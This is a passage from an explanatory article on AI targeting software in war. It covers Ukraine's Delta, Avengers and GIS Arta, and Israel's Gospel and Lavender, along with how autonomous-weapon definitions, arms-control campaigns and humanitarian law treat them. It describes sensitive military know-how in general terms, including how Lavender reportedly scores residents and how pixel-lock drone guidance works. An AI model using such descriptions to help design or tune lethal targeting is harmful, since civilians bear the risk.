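# AI targeting software and the campaigns on autonomous weapons and existential risk

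## Targeting software and the definition of an autonomous weapon before 2023

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and rank people and objects to attack, while a person formally approves each strike. Critics argue that this approval puts the software outside both the campaign against autonomous weapons, whose members object to machines that attack without human intervention, and the campaign against human extinction from AI, whose members worry mainly about far more capable systems. These critics say that armies have automated much of the work of large-scale killing and that neither campaign has addressed this.

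Targeting software is a type of AI decision-support system, which gives people information or recommendations, in this case about whom or what to attack. Gospel and Lavender, which Israel reportedly used in Gaza, are the best-known examples. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Most diplomatic work on military AI has dealt with autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) that this focus "has overshadowed multiple other uses" of the technology, some of which may have more influence on how armies fight.

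Militaries have used computerised decision aids for decades. Older ones follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input, as when a program calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer ones learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to follow how they get from input to output. Nadibaidze and colleagues distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when in many cases it appears to weaken it.

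### Where software and weapons enter the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps by which armed forces decide what to attack, attack it and check the result. Military doctrines divide it in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condensed several published versions into four phases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*.

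In phase one, commanders set the overall goals. Software does little here as yet, although wargaming programs may shape the goals indirectly.

In phase two, staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Decision-support software has its most consequential use in this phase. A program can compare someone's daily habits with those of people already under suspicion and flag that person as a potential target if the patterns match. The result is a nomination, a target that software or an analyst has proposed but a person has yet to approve. Software can also rank nominations, which affects which ones an officer sees and in what order. Other uses are more tentative. One American startup advertised a chatbot to help planners choose a munition, and some commentators think software could improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping critical infrastructure.

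In phase three, forces carry out the attack. Decision-support software can track a target and show which weapons are available. An autonomous weapon works only in this phase, where it identifies, selects and attacks targets. In phase four, staff assess what the attack achieved, and software can help them estimate the damage.

The phases overlap in practice, and work often moves back to an earlier phase as well as forward to the next. The use of force belongs to phase three, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three phases.

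NATO's targeting procedure involves several steps before anyone fires, which Sari (2026) describes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Analysts locate and describe a possible target and, once they know enough, add it to a list of candidates. Reviewers then check whether it is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack. Targets that pass go on a joint list, and commanders rank them and approve some for attack. Finally, the crew or unit carrying out the strike must confirm that it has found the approved target. For targets that appear without warning, staff apply the same criteria in a shorter, less formal process.

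Sari concludes that selecting a target is a gradual narrowing of a large pool rather than a single choice, and that each step could in principle be automated. No existing system automates the whole process, but in some cases automation leaves the operator with little to do except confirm. A human's final approval may therefore depend on many earlier automated judgements.

An autonomous weapon has a narrower task, which is to find and attack particular targets of a general kind that people have already chosen. The standard example is Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition. Its operators send it to a predefined zone, where it stays in the air and searches for radar emissions. It compares each emission with a library of hostile signatures and attacks the source of any match, without anyone confirming the individual radar.

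An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will therefore attack unless something stops it, while the same error by decision-support software causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the risk direct for the weapon and indirect for the software, but add that the distinction can blur. The American Patriot air-defence system works like a decision aid in manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected, and like an autonomous weapon in "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages on its own.

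### The wording of the definitions

The United States was the first government to set out a policy on autonomous weapons, in Directive 3000.09 (Department of Defense, 2012), which took effect in November 2012. The directive's 2023 replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), kept the definition of an autonomous weapon, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, annotated the new version.

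The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon from the user's point of view. According to its *International Committee of the Red Cross position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021), the person who activates such a weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)" or the exact time and place of the strike. The weapon's sensors and a general description of the target, the "target profile", determine all three. The ICRC (2026) has since restated the definition with only small changes.

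States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN weapons treaty whose members decide by consensus. Their Group of Governmental Experts had not agreed on a final definition by June 2026. Sari traced the group's successive wordings, three of which appear in the table below beside the American and Red Cross definitions.

| Who and when | Wording | What leaves out software whose output a person must approve |
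|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 2023 | "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | "engage" and "without further intervention" |
| ICRC, 2021 | "select and apply force to targets without human intervention" | "apply force" and "without human intervention" |
| Geneva expert group, conclusion of 2019 | autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" | Nothing in the phrase itself, but it describes weapons systems only |
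| Geneva group's chair, 2021 | "selecting and engaging to apply force against targets" | "apply force" |
| Geneva group's chair, draft of June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operating the system" | "engage" and "without intervention" |

A program that sends an officer a name and an address does not meet these definitions, because it fires nothing and the officer's approval is a human intervention between the output and the attack. Sari writes that there is always "at least one human decision-making layer" between a decision-support system and any physical effect. The definitions set no minimum standard for that layer, such as how long the officer must take or what evidence the officer must see. An approval after a few seconds therefore has the same effect on the classification as one after two days of study.

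The American text is the most explicit about machine assistance. It has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Such a weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize selected targets and time the shot. It stays semi-autonomous only if the operator keeps control over the decision to select the target. The Department of Defense also exempts "systems that are not weapon systems" from the directive, so software that is not part of a weapon is not covered at all.

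The department defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". If a program has picked out an individual and proposed an attack, it has arguably done most of what this definition describes, and the operator's selection consists of agreeing. The directive contains no test for when that agreement is too cursory to count as control.

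Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are non-lethal systems and some supervised defensive ones. Human Rights Watch also noted that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

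American policy does not forbid full autonomy. The Congressional Research Service (2026) matches the categories to three common phrases: a human "in the loop" selects the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon, a human "on the loop" can monitor and halt an autonomous one, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, called it a myth that the Pentagon requires a human in the loop, though officials often claim that it does. The department requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that can be interpreted broadly.

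Some of the wording has since changed. For about ten weeks in 2024, the Geneva draft also covered systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks", which could have included decision-support software, but the chair's next version omitted the clause. In the United States, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The deadline was 90 days, with a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The essay argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the linked steps from detection to strike, as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring targeting software much closer to the definition. A month later, Tan (2026) favoured a more limited update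 in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, while granting that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Why the line fell at human intervention

The people who first warned about autonomous weapons had drones and robots in mind. *The story so far*, a chronology by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign on the subject, traces the early concern. Four academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. In 2010 Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for urgent consideration of robotic technologies in war. A 2011 report by the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi covered armed drones and autonomous weapons together. In 2012 the British group Article 36 called for a ban on military systems able to select and attack targets autonomously, and Human Rights Watch published *Losing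 Humanity*, its case against "killer robots".

In 2013 Christof Heyns, who had succeeded Alston as special rapporteur, presented a report to the UN Human Rights Council on "lethal autonomous robotics" and called for a global moratorium. Twenty states spoke on the subject for the first time, and Pakistan called for a ban. In November the members of the CCW agreed to take up "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and 87 states attended the first meeting in 2014.

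A remotely piloted drone has a human crew that decides when to fire. Heyns and the campaigners feared a machine that would fire without a human deciding. To them, the human decision to attack looked like the safeguard, so it made sense to define the problem as the lack of one. This definition did not cover the separate worry that a machine could produce more proposals than people can properly check.

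The experts in Geneva also tried to stay neutral about technology, because computing methods change quickly and a definition based on one of them would soon be out of date. Blanchard and Bruun note that the group has mostly declined to treat AI as an essential feature of an autonomous weapon. American policy likewise classifies weapons by what the operator does, and hardly at all by how advanced the machine is. As a result, the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that entered service in 1980, meets the definition or comes close to it, because it can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. A modern machine-learning platform that combines satellite images and intercepted calls into a list of people to attack falls outside the definition as long as somebody approves the list.

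States also needed a scope they could agree on. Modern weapons contain a great deal of automation, for instance in navigation, flight control and communications, and most of it is uncontroversial. In 2014 the ICRC proposed concentrating on the "critical functions" of finding, selecting and attacking targets. The idea gained support because it excluded the other functions. In 2021 the group's chair made this explicit, saying that weapons with autonomy only in other functions "cannot be characterized as autonomous weapons systems".

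States argued for years even over this narrower field. Sari records that in 2018 the United Kingdom distinguished between detecting a target and selecting one, and held that the Phalanx only detects. Other delegations wanted to be sure that a definition would not cover homing missiles they already had. In a body that works by consensus, each such objection is a reason to keep the scope narrow. Including intelligence software, which nearly every advanced military wants and which is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, would probably have made agreement even harder.

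The critics are right that the definition had the effect of excluding targeting software, but little in the record suggests that states or campaigners intended this or acted in bad faith. The definition addressed the question diplomats were asking in 2013. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe a debate that long focused on "the tail end of the targeting process", where the weapon is.

### Two campaigns and the open letter of 2015

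Stop Killer Robots began in New York in October 2012, when seven non-governmental organisations agreed to work together for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. It launched publicly in London in April 2013 and by 2024 had grown to more than 250 organisations in over 70 countries. It follows the humanitarian disarmament approach behind the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which seeks to ban or limit weapons because of the harm they do to people. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for the landmine campaign, was an early supporter.

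The campaign came to demand meaningful human control, which roughly means that a person should understand, judge and be able to stop a use of force. The standard's exact content is disputed, but it requires more than the absence of full autonomy. In 2016, two UN special rapporteurs recommended a prohibition on autonomous weapons "that require no meaningful human control". Read literally, the standard could also apply to an officer who approves targets nominated by a computer without examining them, but the campaign was asking for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

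The existential-risk community has different origins. Its researchers, funders and advocates worry mainly that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. One of its organisations, the Future of Life Institute, was founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from "extreme large-scale risks". In January 2015, after the institute's conference in Puerto Rico, participants published a letter on making AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk gave $10 million towards the research. At that stage, the research agenda attached to the letter still included both lethal autonomous weapons and long-term risk.

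The two campaigns converged in July 2015, when the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented an open letter on autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The institute had helped to organise the letter. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people among the signatories on the day it was announced. Fourteen signatories were current or former presidents of professional associations in the field. Stop Killer Robots lists the letter among the milestones of its cause, as a call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

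The cooperation continued in 2016, when Russell spoke at a campaign event at the United Nations. In 2017 Walsh released another letter, from the founders and directors of more than 100 AI and robotics companies. That same year Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who later became prominent in warning of extinction from AI, signed an appeal to the Canadian government. The researchers had joined forces to stop autonomous weapons as diplomats understood the term, not programs that draw up target lists for human approval.

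### The rules that apply to every attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs attacks regardless of the tools used to plan them, including software that falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Most of the relevant rules appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack also bind states as customary law.

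Distinction means that armed forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They may not target civilian objects, or civilians except while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one under the protocol. A similar presumption protects places normally in civilian use, such as homes and schools. The rule on doubt matters for software that rates how likely people are to belong to an armed group, because any rating short of certainty leaves some doubt, and the attacker has to decide how much doubt rules out an attack.

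The rule of proportionality prohibits commanders from attacking a lawful target if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Commanders must judge each attack on the information available at the time, since the rule sets no fixed ratio.

Article 57 of the protocol requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions before and during it. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Sari argues that verification cannot be complete when an autonomous weapon is activated, because nobody yet knows which person or object the weapon will find. If people have chosen the target beforehand, the operator must verify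 it before launching the attack. When software nominates a target and an officer approves it, the duty to verify therefore falls on the officer and the rest of the human chain of command.

Article 36 of the protocol, from which the British campaign group took its name, applies earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a review, but decision-support software is a harder case. The national definitions that Sari collected tie the word "weapon" to the capacity to kill, injure, damage or destroy, and a program that produces a list does none of this by itself. States would therefore have to review it only if it is a means or method of warfare, and the protocol defines neither term.

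## Ukraine's targeting software, 2014 to 2026

Ukraine's targeting software began with volunteers. In 2014, when government forces were fighting Russian-backed separatists in the east, a group called Aerorozvidka experimented with reconnaissance drones to improve artillery targeting. Target positions reached the guns through a chain of radio calls, and the targets had often gone by the time anyone could fire. Yaroslav Honchar, a founder of the group, described this problem in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front. Most of the targeting software Ukraine has adopted since then shortens that delay.

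### From a drone's camera to a gun

After an assignment with the American group that assists Ukraine's forces, Andreasen (2026) described in *Borrow What Works* how Ukrainian units find, report and attack a target. An operator has thirty live drone feeds open in Vezha, a video program. A second program, Avengers, scans the footage and flags a probable vehicle. A person then checks the footage, decides what the object is and adds it to Delta, a shared digital map, with its coordinates, the time, an image and the name of the account that reported it. Other units can see the entry immediately, and analysts elsewhere can refine it. If the local commander has already delegated the authority to attack, a crew within range can act on the entry without asking a higher headquarters.

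Besides drone video, Delta takes in radio intercepts, satellite images and acoustic sensors' detections of incoming drones and missiles.

Software can also match targets to artillery. GIS Arta, which Ukrainian developers wrote, combines drone footage, satellite images, radar that traces enemy shells back to their source, and reports that observers send by phone. The user picks a target on a touchscreen and the program highlights the batteries within range, according to New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia*. It also matches munitions to targets, so it might assign soldiers in the open to a mortar team and a vehicle to an artillery unit, and a person then orders fire.

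Only the flag from Avengers clearly depends on machine learning. A program can use fixed rules, as older military decision aids did, to place coordinates on a map, calculate a shell's trajectory and find the nearest available gun.

### How much of the software is AI

Another volunteer group, Army SOS, created Kropyva ("nettle") in 2014. A soldier marks an enemy position on an Android tablet, and the program sends it to nearby gun crews and helps them coordinate their fire, as Cooper explains in *….and now something entirely different…*. Forbes Ukraine reported in 2022 that 90 to 95% of Ukrainian gunners used it. Nadibaidze and colleagues found it uncertain whether Kropyva or GIS Arta contains any AI, and noted that some experts call such programs "traditional software". *GIS for the Armed Forces of Ukraine* lists parts of GIS Arta, including a GPS receiver, a digital terrain model and algorithms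 for the guns, none of which needs machine learning.

CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* dates Delta's start to 2016, as a map for soldiers in the Donbas region. The defence ministry took it over in 2023, and Ukraine's defence sector formally adopted it in August 2024. A year later, according to the defence publisher Janes, the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, ordered its use at every level of the armed forces and said it was helping to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day. That figure is for the whole system and isn't broken down to show how much AI contributed.

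Delta is mostly a data-sharing system. According to CSIS, in 2024 military personnel added information on more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, and drone crews planned about 106,000 missions a month in a spreadsheet-like scheduling tool. The AI is mainly in Avengers, which the ministry said was detecting about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week in September 2024. That is roughly 50,000 a month, less than a tenth of what people were entering, though the two counts may overlap. Avengers detected 70% of the enemy equipment visible in Vezha's video, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* (2026). The ministry did not give the false-alarm rate, which matters more to the person checking each flag.

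Other tools use AI to read text. Griselda turns intercepted Russian communications, group chats and other sources into intelligence reports. SPECTR, a chatbot that the ministry's AI centre presented in August 2026, answers questions using data from Delta and other software. Commanders were soon to test it in planning attacks. Ukraine's defence AI chief had earlier told Hunder (2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*) that the advantage will go to the side whose system has more data, understands it better and "proposes solutions". Such software would recommend actions as well as report enemy positions.

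In February 2023 Alex Karp, chief executive of the American data company Palantir, said that its software was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Palantir's MetaConstellation tool combines commercial satellite images, heat-sensor readings and drone footage, and Ukrainian officials have confirmed that the armed forces use the company's software to collect data on Russian troops. But Karp's statement came with no published count of targets, and it is hard to take literally for front-line artillery, because Kropyva is popular among gunners. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) quotes similar marketing of Gotham, another Palantir product, as an "AI-powered kill chain". Palantir also gains from the relationship. In May 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that partners could train their AI models on data from the war.

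Noah Sylvia's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI in November 2026, concluded that Ukraine had gained more from connecting its systems and data than from AI. It found that AI mostly did narrow tasks, such as tracking an object in a video, and that reliable data was often hard to get even for routine purposes.

### How fast the process has become

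The reported times measure different parts of the process, so they do not form a ranking.

| What the time covers | Reported time | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Avengers detects one piece of equipment in video | 2.2 seconds | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026 |
| Griselda delivers information after it enters the system | 28 seconds | Fedorov, then digital minister, October 2023, cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues |
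| GIS Arta, from target acquisition to fire mission | As little as 30 to 45 seconds | New America |
| A Khartiia Corps battalion, from reporting a position to the first artillery rounds | 3 to 5 minutes, down from at least 20 | The battalion's chief of staff, August 2026, to Méheut and Konovalova |

A 155 mm shell takes 75 seconds to travel 25 kilometres, according to RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, so the GIS Arta figure cannot include the shell's flight over that distance. The same study found that Russian targeting cycles took between three and 30 minutes, and described three minutes as close to the limit of what is possible. The Khartiia battalion's figure is therefore plausible, but it comes from one officer in one unit.

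Much of the time saved seems to come from passing messages along faster. In the American procedure that Andreasen compares with Delta, an intelligence section validates a report, a headquarters ranks it and another cell assigns a weapon, and every handoff takes time. With Delta, a person checks the footage once and everyone with access sees the result. That person may look just as carefully, but the change can remove the second and third checks that the slower procedure provided. It is unclear from the accounts of Delta how often those checks caught mistakes.

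### Objects and soldiers at the front

Ukrainian software mostly locates military equipment and troops. One officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the entry for a Russian howitzer, which listed when someone first saw it, how many times Ukrainian units had attacked it, and which units. The next unit could then avoid wasting ammunition on a gun already out of action.

The software also marks individual soldiers. At an underground command post of the First Separate Assault Regiment, screens showed live drone video with coloured frames: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange for uncertain cases. A red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first one missed, and the officer passed the location to drone teams from two other units.

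The soldier was a target because of where he was and what he appeared to be. Nobody needed his name, and no program had to infer from his phone calls or contacts that he belonged to an armed group. This is the main difference from targeting named suspects on a list, who may be at home with their families when they are attacked. The typical errors also differ. At the front, an operator may mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, or a decoy for a real gun, and can often check by watching the video again. It is much harder to check by eye whether someone belongs to an armed group.

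The difference is one of degree. Ukrainian forces also attack buildings on indirect evidence, and some of their tools collect social media posts by Russian soldiers. But for most front-line targets, the software is used to save time, and there is less doubt about who is a fighter.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

Delta sends targets to attack drones as well as to artillery. Some of those drones carry their own AI, mainly because jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone and makes the drone crash.

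The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one remedy, a small module called Underdog from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot flies the drone most of the way, places a cursor over an object on the screen and approves an attack, a step called "pixel lock". The module then steers the drone into the object, even if the object moves or the signal fails. The range was 400 metres in early versions and 2,000 metres by summer 2025. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of that year.

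The Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, works in a similar way. A Ukrainian crew used one near the occupied village of Borysivka, where a surveillance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses. Jamming had already defeated two ordinary drones. The crew checked the building against a map and released the Bumblebee. It lost its signal during the descent but still hit the wall. It was unclear whether the strike harmed any soldiers.

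Such guidance makes an attack much more likely to succeed. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, put the success rate at around 70 to 80%, against 10 to 20% for drones under manual control. Success meant landing within a reasonable radius of the target. AI-enhanced drones were still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them and built nearly two million drones of all kinds. At the end of 2025, drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. In 2026 the defence ministry counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use and wanted every front-line drone to have such features.

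Delta also supplies most of the five million labelled video frames in a ministry collection that Ukrainian companies can use to train drone software to recognise tanks, artillery and infantry. Reconnaissance flights that update Delta's map can therefore also improve the weapons used to attack targets on it.

A drone with pixel lock is still semi-autonomous under the American directive, because the pilot selects the individual target. The Ukrainian company X-Drone, however, has trained drones to search for a type of stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, identify one and hit it without a pilot. If nobody confirms the particular tank, the drone works much like the Harpy and fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. In a single operation, people can then use decision-support software to choose the area and the type of target, and an autonomous weapon to pick the object.

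It is uncertain whether Ukraine has let drones choose human targets. In June 2026, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of a mid-2024 test near Chasiv Yar became public. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without human input. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially does not field weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. It adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. This ban is hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's description of drones that lock on to a target and continue alone, unless it covers only the choice of target. The CSIS study found no formal Ukrainian definition of an autonomous weapon that would settle the matter.

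The technology also remains unreliable. Sylvia reported that Ukraine's Sky Sentinel gun turrets can in theory engage drones autonomously, but crews rarely if ever use the feature because it works badly. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. Russia has nonetheless continued to invest in the technology. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

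### Necessity and the critics' case

Critics can fairly cite Ukraine as evidence of a gap in the diplomacy. Nadibaidze's *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* lists Kropyva, GIS Arta and Palantir's software among the tools that are not a formal topic in the UN talks. The usual objection to killer robots does not apply to these tools either. Peter Asaro, vice chair of Stop Killer Robots, told The New York Times that the capacity to select targets autonomously is a moral line that nobody should cross. X-Drone's software may cross that line, but a duty officer does not cross it by entering a soldier's coordinates in Delta.

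*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes closing part of the gap by regulating any system in which machine learning contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, with or without human oversight. The rules would probably cover Avengers. They would not cover Kropyva if it is ordinary software without machine learning, even though it also helps to kill people faster.

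Ukraine is much weaker evidence for the charge that armies have automated large-scale killing with only nominal human approval. People still enter most of the data, the targets are mainly military, and in the published accounts someone looks at the video before an attack. But those accounts come largely from Ukrainian officers, officials and their foreign supporters, and none measures how long the checks take or how often they stop a strike.

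Ukrainians also defend these tools as a matter of survival. Russia has more soldiers and artillery, and the CSIS study calls the removal of Ukrainian soldiers from direct combat an "existential necessity". OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, found that Kyiv sees unmanned systems as a way to offset Russian firepower and its own shortage of troops. Some developers accept this argument but are uneasy about it. Nazar Bigun, a co-founder of NORDA, said "I think we created the monster", but a military cemetery in Lviv motivates him to continue.

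The argument is a strong reason for Ukraine to have the software. It is a weaker guide to how carefully an officer should check a target, and it depends on Ukraine's circumstances, which other users may not share. Germany is set to become the first NATO country to use Delta (Mukhina, 2026, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*). It will adapt the system for its own forces, without access to Ukraine's combat data, and it has no invading army at its border.

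## The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, 2021 to 2025

Israeli forces reportedly used targeting software in Gaza to identify members of an armed group among 2.3 million residents, and the buildings connected with those members. This task seldom arises at the Ukrainian front. The war in Gaza began after 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240.

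Most of the detail about the software comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call, sister publications that interviewed unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of it. But Israeli officers had described some of the technology in public before the war, and their remarks help in judging both accounts.

### AI in the fighting of May 2021

In Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*, Noah Sylvia of RUSI said that the Israeli air force ran out of targets in Gaza in both 2014 and 2021. The military therefore built a bank of tens of thousands of targets for the next war. In 2019 it had created a directorate with hundreds of officers and soldiers to find targets faster with AI.

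In May 2021 Israel fought Hamas and a smaller group, Islamic Jihad, for eleven days. A senior intelligence officer called AI "a key component and power multiplier" in that campaign, according to The EurAsian Times. Unit 8200, the signals intelligence branch, had developed a program called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which helped to find rocket launchers and other targets. Israel also used a program called Fire Factory in combat for the first time (Sylvia, 2025). Once people have accepted the targets, Fire Factory speeds up the planning of air strikes, for instance by assigning targets to aircraft.

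Senior officers have given very different figures for how many targets AI produced in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, later told the news site Ynet that the new directorate generated 100 targets a day, whereas the army had once produced 50 a year. The Jewish Press (2024) dates the interview to June 2023. *IDF uses 'Target Factory' to process data about Hamas-related locations* (van der Hoeven) reports that Kochavi also said Israel attacked half of them. But according to The Jerusalem Post, a colonel named only as Yoav, who commanded Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, told a conference in early 2023 that digital methods had "helped produce 200 new target assets" in the whole operation. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, also gives the lower figure, stating that about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel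 struck came from the Gospel. Kochavi may have meant a peak day or the output of the whole directorate.

Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who had worked for the Israeli government on targeting, told Brumfiel that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. He thought the Gospel and its associated programs could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days.

Yoav also explained how the unit looked for people. It started with known groups of militants, worked out their close contacts, calculated relevant features for each person, ranked the results and set a threshold. Feedback from intelligence officers then improved the algorithm. Yoav said the unit's methods had helped Israel target at least two Hamas commanders.

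The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, found that the army had plenty of data for training the software on what its analysts accepted as targets, but had not kept data on what they rejected. The software therefore had few examples of things that resemble targets but aren't, and a model trained this way is likely to propose too many targets. Blaise Misztal, the institute's vice president, said in December 2023 that he hoped the army had since fixed this.

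### How the Gospel proposes buildings

Other programs gather and sort intelligence for the Gospel. The exact inputs are secret, but Misztal thought they probably included phone messages, satellite images, drone footage and seismic sensor readings. The Gospel then recommends a target to an analyst, who decides whether to pass it on. Accepted targets can go to the air force, to the navy or, through a phone app called Pillar of Fire, to commanders on the ground.

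The military said in a statement of 2 November 2023 that the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* quotes a passage that describes the aim as "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification.

On 30 November, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* gave a much harsher account, drawing on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the Gospel's recommendations included private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad lived. Senior commanders go into tunnels when fighting starts, so the homes the army could usefully attack were mostly those of junior members. The former officer whose phrase became the title said a person checked the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". A former member of the target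 directorate said the army judged its staff by how many targets they generated.

The number of targets struck did rise steeply. The table shows the totals that +972 Magazine collected and the daily averages calculated from them.

| Fighting in Gaza | Length | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 days | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 days | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 days | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
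| 2021 | 11 days | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 days | 15,000 | 429 |

The Gospel can explain only part of the bombing. By the military's count, half of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes residential towers, universities, banks and government offices. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army attacks such buildings mainly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. It had done so since at least 2014, and finding tower blocks does not require machine learning. A larger target list lets the military keep bombing, but commanders decided which kinds of target to attack and how many. Brumfiel found it unclear how many of the Gospel's recommendations the military had acted on, and NPR could not verify the magazine's account.

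### How Lavender marks people

Abraham's *‘Lavender’* revealed the second program in April 2024. His six sources were intelligence officers who had served in the war and helped generate targets with AI. They said Lavender marks people and the Gospel marks buildings. Mimran had told NPR that the Gospel could also recommend individual fighters, so the two programs' roles may overlap.

According to these officers, the army turned to Lavender after changing its rules on whom it could kill in their homes. In earlier wars, a "human target" was a senior operative, whom the army could bomb in a private house even with civilians nearby. An officer first had to cross-check evidence of the person's role, find their address and establish when they were there. This was feasible for a few dozen names. After 7 October, the army extended the category to everyone in Hamas's military wing, including the junior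 members, whom it had not routinely tracked.

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender analyzes surveillance data about most of Gaza's residents. Its developers trained it on information about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It looks for the same characteristics in everyone else and rates almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. People in the army set the threshold at which a rating makes someone a target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said they lowered it on days when they ran short of targets, because commanders kept shouting for more.

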